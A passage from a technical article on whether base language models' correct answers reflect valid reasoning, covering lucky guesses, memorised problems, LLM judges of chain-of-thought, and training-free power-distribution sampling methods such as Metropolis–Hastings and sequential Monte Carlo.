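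AIME answers are harder to guess, but some of Qwen3-4B-Base's late gains could still be luck. At k = 128, it had not solved 47.5% of the AIME problems. Another 128 uniform guesses would solve about 12% of those, adding 5.7 points to the score, compared with the actual gain of 9.1 points. A model's wrong attempts aren't uniform guesses, so this calculation doesn't show how many of the new answers were lucky, but it does show that guessing alone could add several points.

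Yue and colleagues tried to remove problems that were easy to guess. They asked Qwen2.5-7B to answer the AIME 2024 problems without writing any steps, and dropped those it got right occasionally but less than 5% of the time. On the remaining 18 of 30 problems, the base model still overtook its trained version, and manual checks of rare successes usually found at least one sound solution. The filter is rough, because a flawed derivation might narrow the possible answers enough for a lucky guess, even on a problem the model never guesses directly.

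More sampling doesn't make a given hit more trustworthy. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* shows that a checker's false positives put a ceiling on accuracy that no number of samples can lift. Suppose that a sample is valid with probability v, and that it is invalid but reaches the right answer with probability f. A sample with the right answer is then valid with probability

v / (v + f)

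and k doesn't appear in the formula. If a model writes a valid solution to an AIME problem once in 1,000 samples and reaches the right number by luck equally often, half of its hits are luck. If it writes a valid solution in 20% of samples, the same amount of luck hardly matters.

A guessed program is less likely to be marked correct than a guessed math answer, because it has to pass every test. Gemma-2B's 7.1% on CodeContests is therefore better evidence of problem-solving than Pythia's much higher score on MATH.

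### Remembered problems

A model can also reach the right answer because the problem was in its pretraining data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested for this by giving models the first 60% of a problem and counting how often they reproduced the rest exactly.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
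| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In one case, Qwen2.5-7B was given only the opening of a question about how many whole numbers n above 1 have some property. It generated the missing condition, that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and then worked out the right answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B generated a different question. Across MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6% of the problems when given 60% of their text.

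Qwen2.5-7B's pass@256 of 96.2% on MATH500 is therefore weak evidence of how it would do on new problems. The trained versions started with the same memorized problems, so contamination could raise both curves, though not necessarily by the same amount. Contamination is a less likely explanation for the base model's lead on Minerva, because the Qwen models could almost never complete the text of those problems.

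Wu and colleagues also generated new arithmetic expressions with 1 to 20 operations, which no model could have memorised. With the chat template, which formats the question as a conversation, the Qwen2.5 models' accuracy fell gradually as the number of operations grew. Without the template, accuracy peaked at three operations and then declined.

They report similar signs of memorisation in Qwen3, so the more recent AIME scores may include some remembered solutions. The results by year suggest that memorisation isn't the main source of these scores, because it should favour the older exams, which have had more time to spread online. In the main run by Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Base did better on the newer exams, with a pass@16 of 20% on 2022, 27% on 2023, and 37% on both 2024 and 2025. This evidence is weak, since each year has only 30 problems and some exams are harder than others.

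### When every sample fails

Failures are also easy to misread. Setting the chance of n failures in a row, (1 − p)^n, to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on the success rate p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 128 failures, the success rate could still be as high as 2.3%. This upper bound falls to about 0.3% after 1,024 failures and 0.03% after 10,000, but no finite number of failures brings it to zero.

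Each Pythia model tested on CodeContests failed in all 1.4 million attempts, 10,000 on each of 140 problems. Its average success rate across the problems was therefore below about two in a million, with 95% confidence, which is a tighter bound than failures on a single problem would give. A success rate that low is useless in practice, but the failures don't prove that the models could never write a correct program.

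Which problems a model solves in repeated sampling depends partly on chance. On AIME 2024, Yue and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. But a model with a 1 in 1,024 success rate on a problem has only a 63% chance of solving it in 1,024 samples, so two runs of the same model would give different results nearly half the time. Chance could therefore account for part of the four-problem gap. One success in 1,024 samples is also compatible with a success rate anywhere from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180.

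Schaeffer and colleagues forecast results at larger k despite these gaps. They can't measure success rates between zero and 1/n, but they know how many problems fall in that range. They fit a smooth distribution to the success rates of the whole benchmark, including this group, and calculate pass@k from it. On artificial data, this method estimated the power law's exponent with about a tenth of the usual error. However, it assumes that enough samples would eventually solve every problem, because the fitted distribution gives each one a success rate above zero.

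Some failures come from the experiment's settings. A token limit, like top-p sampling, can make success impossible, and it does so for any problem whose shortest solution is longer than the limit. Brown and colleagues allowed 512 tokens, which would cut off many of the long traces that newer models write. In the AIME tests by Zhang and colleagues, 12.2% of the ordinary base-model samples gave no final answer even with a limit of 8,192 tokens.

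The tests and answer keys can be wrong too. Of the 122 CodeContests problems that came with Python solutions, 35 had a supposedly correct solution that failed the tests. Llama-3-70B-Instruct solved all but one of 128 GSM8K problems when given 10,000 attempts at each. The right answer to the remaining problem is $3.50, but the key gives $3. The smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct sometimes answered $3, so the grading program counted the problem as solved.

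## Are the steps valid when the answer is right?

Three of the four traces for the baker problem end in the right answer, but only one of them is strictly valid. Pass@k counts all three. Finding out how many of a base model's right answers come from valid steps requires checking the steps, which researchers have done with human readers, other language models and programs.

### Reading traces by hand

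Brown and colleagues read GSM8K solutions by hand to check their repeated-sampling results, but those solutions came from instruction-tuned models. Yue and colleagues did the same for a base model and a version of it trained with reinforcement learning. For each model, they took the problems it solved at least once but in fewer than 5% of samples, and read every trace that reached the right answer. The table shows how many of these problems had at least one trace with correct reasoning.

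| Test | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| AIME 2024 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

They left out a seventh AIME problem for the base model because its trace skipped too many steps to judge.

These samples are very small. Five out of six is compatible with a true share from 36% to almost 100%, and 24 out of 25 is compatible with anything above about 80%. The differences between the two columns are too small to distinguish from chance.

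Finding at least one correct trace is also a weak test. A model that solves an AIME problem in just under 5% of 1,024 samples produces about 50 right answers. If only one in twenty of those had valid steps, the chance of finding at least one valid trace would still be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. The check is decent evidence that the base model can write a valid trace for most of these problems, but it doesn't measure what share of its right answers have valid steps.

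Human readers miss errors too. Yue and colleagues selected the trace about the town's residents by hand as correct, although it contains two addition errors that cancel out. A stricter reader might have passed fewer problems.

### Adding a judge to pass@k

Hundreds of thousands of traces are too many to read by hand, so Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to grade the reasoning in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. Their measure, CoT-pass@k, uses the same formula as pass@k but counts a sample as a success only if its final answer is right and the grader marks its reasoning as correct. If four of ten samples have the right answer but the grader marks the reasoning as correct in only one of those four, pass@5 is 0.98 and CoT-pass@5 is 0.5.

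The judge was DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters. Its instructions were to go through the solution step by step, list any errors or missing steps, and decide whether the reasoning was sound and free of errors. The instructions didn't cover mistakes that the solution later corrects, so the judge could have applied either strict validity or validity after correction.

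The judge assessed each trace three times, and Wen and colleagues reported results under three rules: at least one approval, a majority, or all three. If each assessment independently had a 20% chance of approving an invalid trace, the trace would pass 49% of the time under the first rule, 10% under the second and 0.8% under the third. But if the judge can't recognise a particular error, it will probably miss the error all three times, and the stricter rules won't help.

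Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version of it trained by reinforcement learning. On pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained one as k grew, and sometimes overtook it. On CoT-pass@k, where a judge also checks the reasoning, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The base model therefore lost more from the added check. AIME 2025 is the better evidence, because the exam took place after the base model's training data ended. The effect was much weaker on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, where the base model soon found approved solutions, and training brought no improvement on Minerva.

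The base-model traces that Wen and colleagues print show how a right answer can come from wrong steps. One AIME 2024 problem colours each corner of a regular octagon red or blue at random, and asks for the probability that some rotation moves every blue corner to a place where a red one had been. The solution counts the colourings that work, out of 256:

| Blue corners | Correct count | Count in the trace |
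|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 28 | 20 |
| 3 | 56 | 40 |
| 4 | 22 | 46 |
| Total | 115 | 115 |

Three of the five counts are wrong, but the total is right. This could be a coincidence, or the model may have learned the answer from its training text, since the exam is older than Qwen2.5.

In another problem, about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola, the model treated the rhombus as a square. This would have led to 960 if the rest of the working had been correct, but a mistake with the coordinates halved the result to 480, the right answer. In a problem about a tetrahedron, the model set up formulas with several wrong entries, skipped the calculation and stated the correct answer, 104. These traces are invalid regardless of how reliable the judge is.

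When Wen and colleagues repeated the training on final answers themselves, the model learned to answer most of the easier training problems correctly almost every time, but the judge still found flaws in a substantial share of its traces.

### Does the judge notice errors?

The value of CoT-pass@k depends on whether the judge can tell valid reasoning from invalid. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo, 2026) tested this by deliberately damaging solutions. It started with 720 solutions that had the right answer, 144 from each of five tests: AIME 2026, its Turkish and Portuguese translations, a Turkish olympiad and Portuguese school exams.

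A program made four damaged copies of each solution. In the first, it changed a single number near the middle. In the second, it deleted the last quarter of the reasoning but kept the final answer. In the third, it changed the final answer only at the end, and in the fourth, it changed that number everywhere it appeared. The new numbers were close to the old ones, for example with two digits swapped.

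DeepSeek's V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and the judge from the original study each evaluated all 3,600 texts three times, using Wen and colleagues' prompt with small additions for the other languages. The table shows the share of texts each model accepted under the majority rule.

| Version of the solution | V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | Original judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed mid-solution | 93% | 98% | 92% |
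| Last quarter of reasoning deleted | 85% | 92% | 87% |
| Final answer changed at the end | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Final answer changed throughout | 25% | 54% | 62% |

Changing a number in the middle of a solution made no measurable difference to any judge's verdicts. V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 rejected most solutions whose final answer no longer matched the reasoning, but accepted more when the wrong answer appeared throughout. A judge that checked the mathematics shouldn't become more lenient when more of the solution is wrong. Taşaltı and colleagues conclude that these two judges respond mainly to whether the reasoning and the answer agree. The original judge didn't show this pattern, but it accepted most of the wrong answers, and when it gave three verdicts on an unedited solution, they disagreed 22% of the time.

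Nobody checked by hand whether each changed number in this test affected later steps, so some edits may have been closer to typos than to broken reasoning. The unedited solutions may also have contained errors, since they were selected only for having the right answer. They all came from Qwen3.5 models in thinking mode, whose typical solutions ran to 12,000 tokens or more on the competition tests. A base model's short solution that mistakes a rhombus for a square may be easier to reject than a solution of that length with one wrong digit.

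Stronger judges might do better, but Taşaltı and colleagues cite a concurrent study, *An enigma of artificial reason* (2026), in which frontier models judged as flawless up to half of a set of solutions that had correct answers but invalid reasoning.

### What survives of the original claim

Taşaltı and colleagues also measured how far CoT-pass@64 fell below pass@64 for ten models, on all the tests except the Portuguese exams. With Qwen3.6 as the judge, the average gap was 19.7 percentage points for the older Qwen2.5 models and 4.1 points for the newer Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models. Where both were available, the table lists base models separately from tuned models that had thinking switched off.

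| Model | Gap for the base model | Gap for the tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.6 points | 22.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 20.5 points | 20.5 points |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.8 points | 4.9 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.0 points | 3.3 points |

In these results, base models never lose more than their tuned versions. The large gap is specific to the Qwen2.5 family, not base models in general. This doesn't refute Wen and colleagues' comparison, because Taşaltı and colleagues didn't test DAPO-Qwen-32B, whose reinforcement learning differs from ordinary instruction tuning.

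The gap is smaller for the newer models partly because Qwen3.6 approved 94.8% of their right answers, against 61.6% for the older models. The newer models also tend to reach the right answer many times on each problem they solve, and a problem passes the check if the judge approves one trace. If the judge rejects each right answer independently with a probability of 38%, a problem with five right answers fails less than 1% of the time. The gap therefore comes mostly from problems that a model rarely solves, where lucky answers also make up the largest share of successes.

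We can use the approval rate to estimate how many right answers are valid. Let v be the valid share, s the chance that the judge approves a valid trace and u the chance that it approves an invalid one. The overall approval rate is then

A = s × v + u × (1 − v), so v = (A − u) / (s − u)

For the Qwen2.5 models, A is 0.616. If s is 0.98, the rate at which Qwen3.6 approved unedited solutions, v would be 63% if the judge approved no invalid traces (u = 0), 46% if u were 0.3, and 24% if u were 0.5. If the judge often rejected valid solutions for skipping steps, v would be higher. The estimate is very uncertain because u is unknown for real Qwen2.5 errors.

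But u must be lower for these traces than for the solutions with one changed number. Qwen3.6 approved 98% of those damaged solutions, and if it had approved Qwen2.5's flawed traces as often, its approval rate for Qwen2.5's traces could hardly have fallen to 62%. It must be rejecting traces for more obvious faults, which could be serious errors like those in the octagon and rhombus traces, missing steps or poor presentation.

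The best-supported part of the original claim is that many of Qwen2.5's right answers, especially the rare ones, come with reasoning that even a lenient judge rejects. Four judges produced average gaps for these models within two points of one another, though they could also agree because they miss the same errors. The claim also assumes that an approved trace is valid, which is less well supported. CoT-pass@k may therefore overstate how often the base and trained models reason correctly, and we can't tell which model's score it inflates more.

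A small gap between the two measures can also be an artefact. When Gemma 4 judged the Qwen3.5 models, it ran out of tokens on between a third and a half of its judgements, so those judgements couldn't count as approvals. The measured gap averaged 5.7 points in thinking mode, and counting the unfinished judgements as approvals removed 93% of it.

### Right on 48% of problems, approved on 16%

*Steepest Paths First* (Lin, Fang and Yan, 2026) reports a much larger gap. It selected 50 MATH problems that a model had failed in all of its first 64 samples, and drew another 192 samples for each. The model reached the right answer at least once on 48% of the problems, but the judge, Qwen3.8-27B, approved a trace with the right answer on only 16%.

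The paper calls this model the "pre-RL base" because Lin and colleagues hadn't yet applied their own reinforcement learning to it. It is Qwen3-0.6B after instruction tuning, with a prompt that switches off its thinking mode, so it isn't a base model in the sense used here.

The size of the gap depends heavily on that prompt. With thinking switched on and a higher token limit, the same weights gave these results:

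| Qwen3-0.6B before further training | Right answer at least once | Approved trace at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking off, up to 8,192 tokens | 48% | 16% |
| Thinking on, up to 16,384 tokens | 60% | 50% |

A third of the solved problems had an approved trace with thinking off, compared with five in six with thinking on. A low CoT-pass@k can therefore mean that the prompt makes the model less likely to write out its reasoning, much as a poor opening lowered Olmo's pass@1.

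The choice of problems also matters. The model had already failed each one 64 times, so any success was likely to be rare, and MATH answers are fairly easy to guess, as Yona and colleagues' list of common answers showed. We should expect a high rate of unsupported right answers from a very small model on problems selected this way. That rate isn't a good estimate for larger base models, or for problems that a model solves regularly.

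### How the chance of success moves along a trace

Another way to look for guesses is to stop a trace partway and see how often the model succeeds from there. In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) define the potential of a partial trace as the probability that the model will reach the right answer from that point. They divided each trace into 20 parts and estimated the potential after each by sampling 128 continuations.

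If the potential stays near zero until the last moment, the earlier reasoning hasn't made the right answer any more likely, and the answer may be a guess. Bachmann and colleagues flagged a trace as a late spike if its potential was still below 5% at the second-to-last point. In one such trace, Qwen3-0.6B worked on a problem at length without making progress, then gave the correct answer, 80, and wrote that its reasoning didn't support it.

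The table shows what share of traces with right answers had a late spike, excluding problems the model always solved. HumanEval is the set of 164 programming tasks that Chen and colleagues introduced.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20% | 1% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6% | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5% | 1.5% | not reported |
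| Qwen3-0.6B, reasoning | 10% | 1.4% | not reported |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 0% | 0.9% | not reported |

The paper describes the Qwen2.5 and Llama models only as non-reasoning models, and at least one of its examples comes from an instruction-tuned version, so the results can't be attributed to base models alone. They do suggest that the models guess mostly on hard problems. Removing the flagged traces lowered pass@k considerably for both Qwen2.5 models on AIME 2025.

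The low rates on MATH-500 partly reflect the 5% threshold. If a model has a 10% chance of guessing an answer, its potential can stay above 5%, and then the method won't flag the guess. For a multiple-choice test with four options, Bachmann and colleagues raised the threshold to 25% and found late-spike rates of 19% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 17.6% for Llama-3.1-8B.

A late spike may also come from a valid solution rather than a guess, if the last step is the one the model usually gets wrong. Bachmann and colleagues found several steps that were hard for the model in this way, though earlier in the traces. On an AIME problem about a woman's morning walk, a Qwen2.5 model's potential barely rose when it set up the equations and found her walking speed. Most of the increase came when it substituted that speed into an equation, a step most people would find easier.

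The potential also measures progress towards the right answer, not validity. The invalid roll trace goes from 6 × 8 = 46 to 46 − 30 = 18. With invented numbers, its potential might start at 0.6, fall to 0.05 after the first mistake and rise to 0.95 after the second. It would fall after the first because most continuations would correctly subtract 30 from 46 and get 16. Bachmann and colleagues call a rise of at least 40 percentage points between neighbouring parts an insight, unless it comes at the very end. In a longer solution, a second error that cancelled out the first could therefore count as an insight.

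They also prove that, averaged over traces that end in the right answer, the potential never falls from one token to the next. This is a result of selecting the successes. Suppose that the potential is 0.2, and that the next step raises it to 0.8 with a probability of 0.2 or lowers it to 0.05 with a probability of 0.8. Over all traces, the average stays at 0.2:

0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.2

But 80% of the traces that eventually succeed take the better step, so their average potential rises to

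0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.65

The same calculation applies if the "better step" is a lucky mistake, so a rising average is not evidence of valid reasoning. Individual traces also often don't rise steadily. Only 42% of Qwen2.5-7B's successful AIME traces avoided a drop of more than 10 points between neighbouring parts.

### Parsers, unit tests and proof assistants

Programs can check some kinds of reasoning without relying on a model's judgement. The strictest check so far on base models is the parser for the synthetic school and zoo problems. It works only because the researchers generated the problems themselves and trained their small models to write solutions that it could read.

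Ordinary programming problems can be checked with unit tests, which are hard to pass by guessing. This fits the near-absence of late spikes on HumanEval. Yue and colleagues found that pass@k curves cross in programming as they do in mathematics, which suggests that lucky answers don't explain all of the crossing, though their programming experiments didn't start from base models.

Unit tests also evaluate the program rather than the reasoning trace, so a model can write a confused explanation followed by a working program and still pass. A program can even pass with a mistake in it if none of the tests trigger the mistake.

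A proof assistant such as Lean comes closest to testing strict validity. The model writes its proof in a formal language, and a program checks that every inference follows from the axioms and earlier results. Lean would reject 6 × 8 = 46 whatever came after it. The chance f of an invalid success in the formula v / (v + f) is then practically zero, so even one accepted proof in 10,000 samples is valid. This removes the main weakness of pass@k at large k, as long as the formal statement matches the original problem.

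A failure in Lean is harder to interpret, because a model may understand an argument but not know how to write it in the formal language. Most published Lean results also come from systems with further training in formal proof, often combined with a search that uses Lean's feedback, so they don't measure how often an ordinary base model's written solution to an AIME problem is valid at every step.

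## How can a sampler favour good whole traces without training?

A proof assistant can pick out one valid trace from thousands of invalid ones, but a sampler that uses only the base model must rely on the model's own probabilities. It can use them to choose single tokens, final answers or whole traces, and these methods can lead to different results.

The differences are easy to calculate in a toy model adapted from an example by Karan and Du. The model writes two tokens, each a or b. It writes ab with probability 0.44, ba and bb with probability 0.28 each, and never writes aa. The first token is therefore a with probability 0.44 and b with probability 0.56.

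### Choosing tokens, answers or responses

Greedy decoding starts with b, the more probable first token, and produces ba or bb. Each has a probability of 0.28, so greedy decoding misses the most probable text, ab.

Low-temperature sampling also adjusts each token's probability without considering what can follow it. A temperature of 0.5 squares each next-token probability and rescales the results, which lowers the chance of starting with "a" from 0.44 to 0.38. The same could happen to good openings in real responses. Olmo-3-7B began 29% of its responses with the helpful blank line and 56% with the single line break. If these were the probabilities of two competing tokens, a temperature of 0.25 would cut the chance of the better opening to about 7%.

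Majority voting, also known as self-consistency, draws N responses and returns the most common final answer, regardless of the steps that led to it. With enough samples, this is the answer with the highest total probability over all the traces that reach it. If 40% of samples are right and no wrong answer exceeds 10%, the vote will almost always be right. But if one wrong answer has 45%, drawing more samples makes the vote more likely to return it. The method also needs answers that can be compared automatically, so code and proofs require some other measure of agreement.

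One form of best-of-N sampling draws N whole responses and keeps the one with the highest probability under the model. This tends to favour short responses, because each token multiplies the response's probability by a number no greater than 1. For example, a 200-token response with a typical token probability of 0.7 beats a 600-token response with a typical token probability of 0.8. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, also tested a version that ranks responses by their average log-probability per token, which would choose the 600-token response in this example.

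### The power distribution

Karan and Du proposed sampling from the power distribution, which raises the probability of each complete text x to a power α above 1 and rescales:

π(x) = p(x)^α / Z, where Z is the sum of p(x′)^α over all texts x′

With α = 1, this is the base model's own distribution. With α = 4, the value they mostly used, a text that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

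People often assume that sampling at a temperature of 1/α does the same thing. In the toy model with α = 2, it has the opposite effect on the first token:

| Text | Base model | Temperature 0.5 | Power distribution, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| ba | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| bb | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.22 |

The difference lies in the order of two operations. Before rescaling, the power distribution gives a token the sum of the powers of all its continuations. Low temperature gives it the power of their sum:

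power distribution: a gets 0.44² = 0.194, and b gets 0.28² + 0.28² = 0.157

low temperature: a gets 0.44² = 0.194, and b gets (0.28 + 0.28)² = 0.314

Dividing each weight by the total for its row gives a a probability of 0.55 under the power distribution and 0.38 under low temperature.

*Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains this by how each method rescales probabilities. The power distribution divides every text by the same number, Z, while low-temperature sampling rescales at each token. After b, the two squared probabilities add up to 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, so low-temperature sampling doubles them. This restores the weight that ba and bb would otherwise lose because the probability after b is split evenly between two tokens. As the temperature approaches zero, low-temperature sampling becomes greedy decoding, but as α grows without limit, the power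 distribution puts all its weight on the single most probable text.

Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, give an example closer to reasoning. Asked for 2 + 2, an imaginary model starts a calculation 40% of the time and then answers 4 in 95% of cases. Otherwise it guesses, and answers 4 in 55% of cases. With α = 4 and a matching temperature of 0.25, the outcomes are:

| Trace | Base model | Low temperature | Power distribution |
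|---|---|---|---|
| Calculates, answers 4 | 38% | 16% | 55% |
| Calculates, answers 5 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Guesses 4 | 33% | 58% | 31% |
| Guesses 5 | 27% | 26% | 14% |

Low temperature raises the share of right answers from 71% to 74% but more than halves the share that come from a calculation, while the power distribution raises both shares.

This advantage depends on the correct calculation having only one wording. If the model could write it in two equally likely ways, each would have a probability of 0.19 instead of 0.38. Their fourth powers would add up to an eighth of the original weight, and sampling from the power distribution would produce a correct calculation only 13% of the time. In general, splitting a solution into m equally likely wordings divides its weight by m^(α−1), even though the mathematics is the same.

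### Rewriting a trace by trial and error

Nobody can sample from the power distribution directly, because Z is a sum over every possible text. Karan and Du use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method from statistics that repeatedly proposes a change to a sample and accepts or rejects it. Their version works as follows:

1. The program samples a block of 192 tokens from the base model at a temperature of 1/α, which is 0.25.
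2. It picks a random cut point anywhere in the response so far.
3. It keeps the text before the cut and samples a new ending, up to the end of the current block.
4. It replaces the old version x with the new version x′ with probability A, and otherwise keeps x.
5. After ten rounds of steps 2 to 4, it adds another block and repeats the process, until the response ends or reaches 3,072 tokens.

The acceptance probability is

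A = min(1, [p(x′)^α × q(x | x′)] / [p(x)^α × q(x′ | x)])

where q(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ when the current version is x. The first factor in the numerator and denominator favours the more probable text. The second corrects for the fact that the program proposes some texts more often than others. Z would appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels.

Suppose the toy program currently has ba, the cut falls before the first token, and the new version is ab. The fraction is (0.44²/0.28²) × (0.31/0.38), or about 2, so the program always accepts ab. For a move from ab to ba, the fraction is about one half, so the program accepts ba about half the time. The initial response, drawn at low temperature, is ab with probability 0.38. After ten rounds of this process, the probability is 0.55, which matches the power distribution.

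In the baker problem, a draft might say 6 × 8 = 42. If the cut falls just before 42, the model gets another chance to write 48. It may get more chances in later blocks, because later cuts can fall anywhere. The program accepts or rejects each new ending based only on its probabilities, without checking the multiplication.

With enough rounds, the method is guaranteed to approach the power distribution, because a cut at the beginning makes any text reachable. Top-p sampling would break this guarantee by making some texts impossible to propose. The number of rounds needed can grow exponentially with length, so ten rounds may be enough for two tokens but far too few for 600.

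### What the rewriting costs

When the response is k blocks long, a random cut leaves kB/2 tokens to rewrite on average, where B is the block size. With N rounds per block and a final length of T tokens, the program generates about

N × T² / (4B)

tokens. Ordinary sampling generates T, so the cost is N × T/(4B) times as high. For N = 10, B = 192 and an average response of 679 tokens on MATH500, Karan and Du get 8.84. The multiplier itself grows with length and would reach 40 for a response of 3,072 tokens.

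*Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) uses a fuller formula, 1 + N × (T/B + 1)/4, which also counts the original draft and gives about 12 for the same settings. The delay is even longer in practice because each round must finish before the next can begin, so a graphics processor can't run them in parallel. On MATH500, Azizi and colleagues measured 16 to 28 times the delay of ordinary sampling across four models.

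A sampler can save effort by choosing better cut points. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, observed that models are nearly certain about most tokens in a trace, and that the uncertain ones come in clusters. Rewriting a stretch of near-certain tokens mostly reproduces it, so their sampler skips blocks in which the model is never very uncertain, and elsewhere places most cuts shortly before an uncertain token. It also draws several new endings at once. Exact sampling would require another correction because the cut points are no longer uniformly random, but the researchers omit it and report that doing so makes almost no difference.

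Another variant is meant to keep the sampler from getting stuck on a plausible but wrong solution. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (Theodoropoulos, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) runs several Metropolis–Hastings chains with different values of α. Chains with a low α explore more varied traces, and neighbouring chains can swap whole responses. If the chain with the lower α has the more probable response, a proposed swap is always accepted. The program already has both probabilities, so a swap needs no further model computation.

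They also found a flaw in Karan and Du's code. Once a response had ended, the code generated new endings only up to the response's current length, so a rewrite could shorten the response but never lengthen it. A correct acceptance rule would reject the shortening because it could not be reversed, but the code could accept it.

The effect appears in a hypothetical model that stops or continues with equal probability at each token, up to a limit of two tokens. With α = 2, two-token responses should make up a third of the samples, but the flawed version of the sampler eventually produces none. Letting every rewrite run to the same maximum length, however short the current response is, fixes the problem.

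### Looking ahead before choosing

Ji and colleagues avoid rewriting by correcting each choice before the program makes it. They show that the power distribution gives the next token v a weight of

p(v)^α × L(v), where L(v) is the sum of p(continuation | v)^α over all continuations

Low-temperature sampling uses only the first factor. The second, a look-ahead factor, is large when a few continuations hold most of the probability. In the toy model, it is 1 for a, because only b can follow, and 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 for b. The weights are then 0.44² × 1 = 0.194 for a and 0.56² × 0.5 = 0.157 for b, the same as before.

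Real models have too many continuations to add up, but L(v) also equals the average of p(continuation | v)^(α−1) over continuations sampled from the base model, so the program can estimate it by drawing a few. Ji and colleagues considered eight candidates at a time, drew eight continuations of each, and worked in blocks rather than looking ahead at every token. Stopping the continuations early saves time but ignores whatever would have come later.

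Dividing one estimate by a sum of others introduces a bias, even if each estimate is right on average. With M continuations per candidate, this bias shrinks in proportion to 1/M. To reduce it further, the program recalculates the probabilities M times, leaving out a different continuation each time, and uses the differences to correct the original result. The remaining bias shrinks in proportion to 1/M². In the slowest comparison, the method took an average of 0.22 minutes per problem, while Metropolis–Hastings took 2.5 minutes.

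Eight continuations may still give a poor estimate. If the natural logarithms of two continuations' probabilities differ by 10, then with α = 4 their contributions to the average differ by a factor of e³⁰, or about 10¹³. Talwar and colleagues point out that real differences can be in the hundreds, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the most probable continuation. In effect, the program chooses the candidate that led to the most probable continuation it drew.

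### Keeping many partial traces

Instead of rewriting one trace, Azizi and colleagues extend 64 partial traces side by side. Statisticians call this sequential Monte Carlo and the partial traces particles. The program adds one token at a time to each trace, at a temperature of 1/α, and multiplies the trace's weight by

p(token)^α / q(token)

where q(token) is the token's probability at that temperature. This ratio equals the sum of p(v)^α over all possible next tokens v, so it doesn't depend on which token the program drew. Azizi and colleagues prove that no other way of choosing the next token from the text so far makes the weights as stable.

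In the toy model, every trace gets the same factor for its first token. The factor for the second token is 1 after a and 0.5 after b. About 38% of the traces start with a, but each has twice the weight of a trace that starts with b, so their share of the total weight is 0.38/(0.38 + 0.62 × 0.5), or 0.55. The program returns one finished trace at random, with probability proportional to its weight.

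Over hundreds of tokens, a few traces can end up with almost all the weight. With α = 4, a step multiplies a trace's weight by 0.89 if the model gives one token a probability of 0.97 and another 0.03, but by 0.016 if four tokens are equally likely. A single uncertain step can therefore reduce a trace's weight relative to another's by a factor of more than 50, even if all four tokens lead to valid solutions.

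To limit the imbalance, the program calculates an effective number of traces,

1 / (W₁² + W₂² + … + W₆₄²)

where the weights W add up to 1. It is 64 if all the weights are equal and 1 if one trace has everything. The program checks this number every 64 tokens. If it is below 32, the program copies traces with high weights, drops those with low weights, and makes all the weights equal again. It also raises α gradually from 1 to 4 over the first 100 tokens, so that early differences don't eliminate too many traces. Because a processor can extend all 64 at once, the delay on MATH500 was only 1.5 to 3.1 times that of ordinary sampling.

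These weights depend only on the tokens in a trace so far. After the first token of the toy model, traces starting with a and b have equal weights, so the program might drop those starting with a just before their advantage appears. *The Model Knows, the Decoder Finds* (Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with Auxiliary Particle Power Sampling. The method extends up to 32 partial traces in blocks, and looks ahead only when deciding which ones to copy or drop. For each trace it examines, it draws two short continuations, estimates the look-ahead factor from them, and multiplies the trace's weight by the square root of the estimate. The continuations affect which traces survive but don't become part of them.

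This method uses look-ahead to choose which traces to keep, rather than what to write next, as Ji and colleagues do. It needs fewer continuations, but the two short ones it uses give only a rough idea of how a long solution will end. Nguyen and colleagues also trained a small network to predict the look-ahead factor from the base model's internal state. That version is faster but requires training, although the base model's weights don't change.

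### How close do they get to the target?

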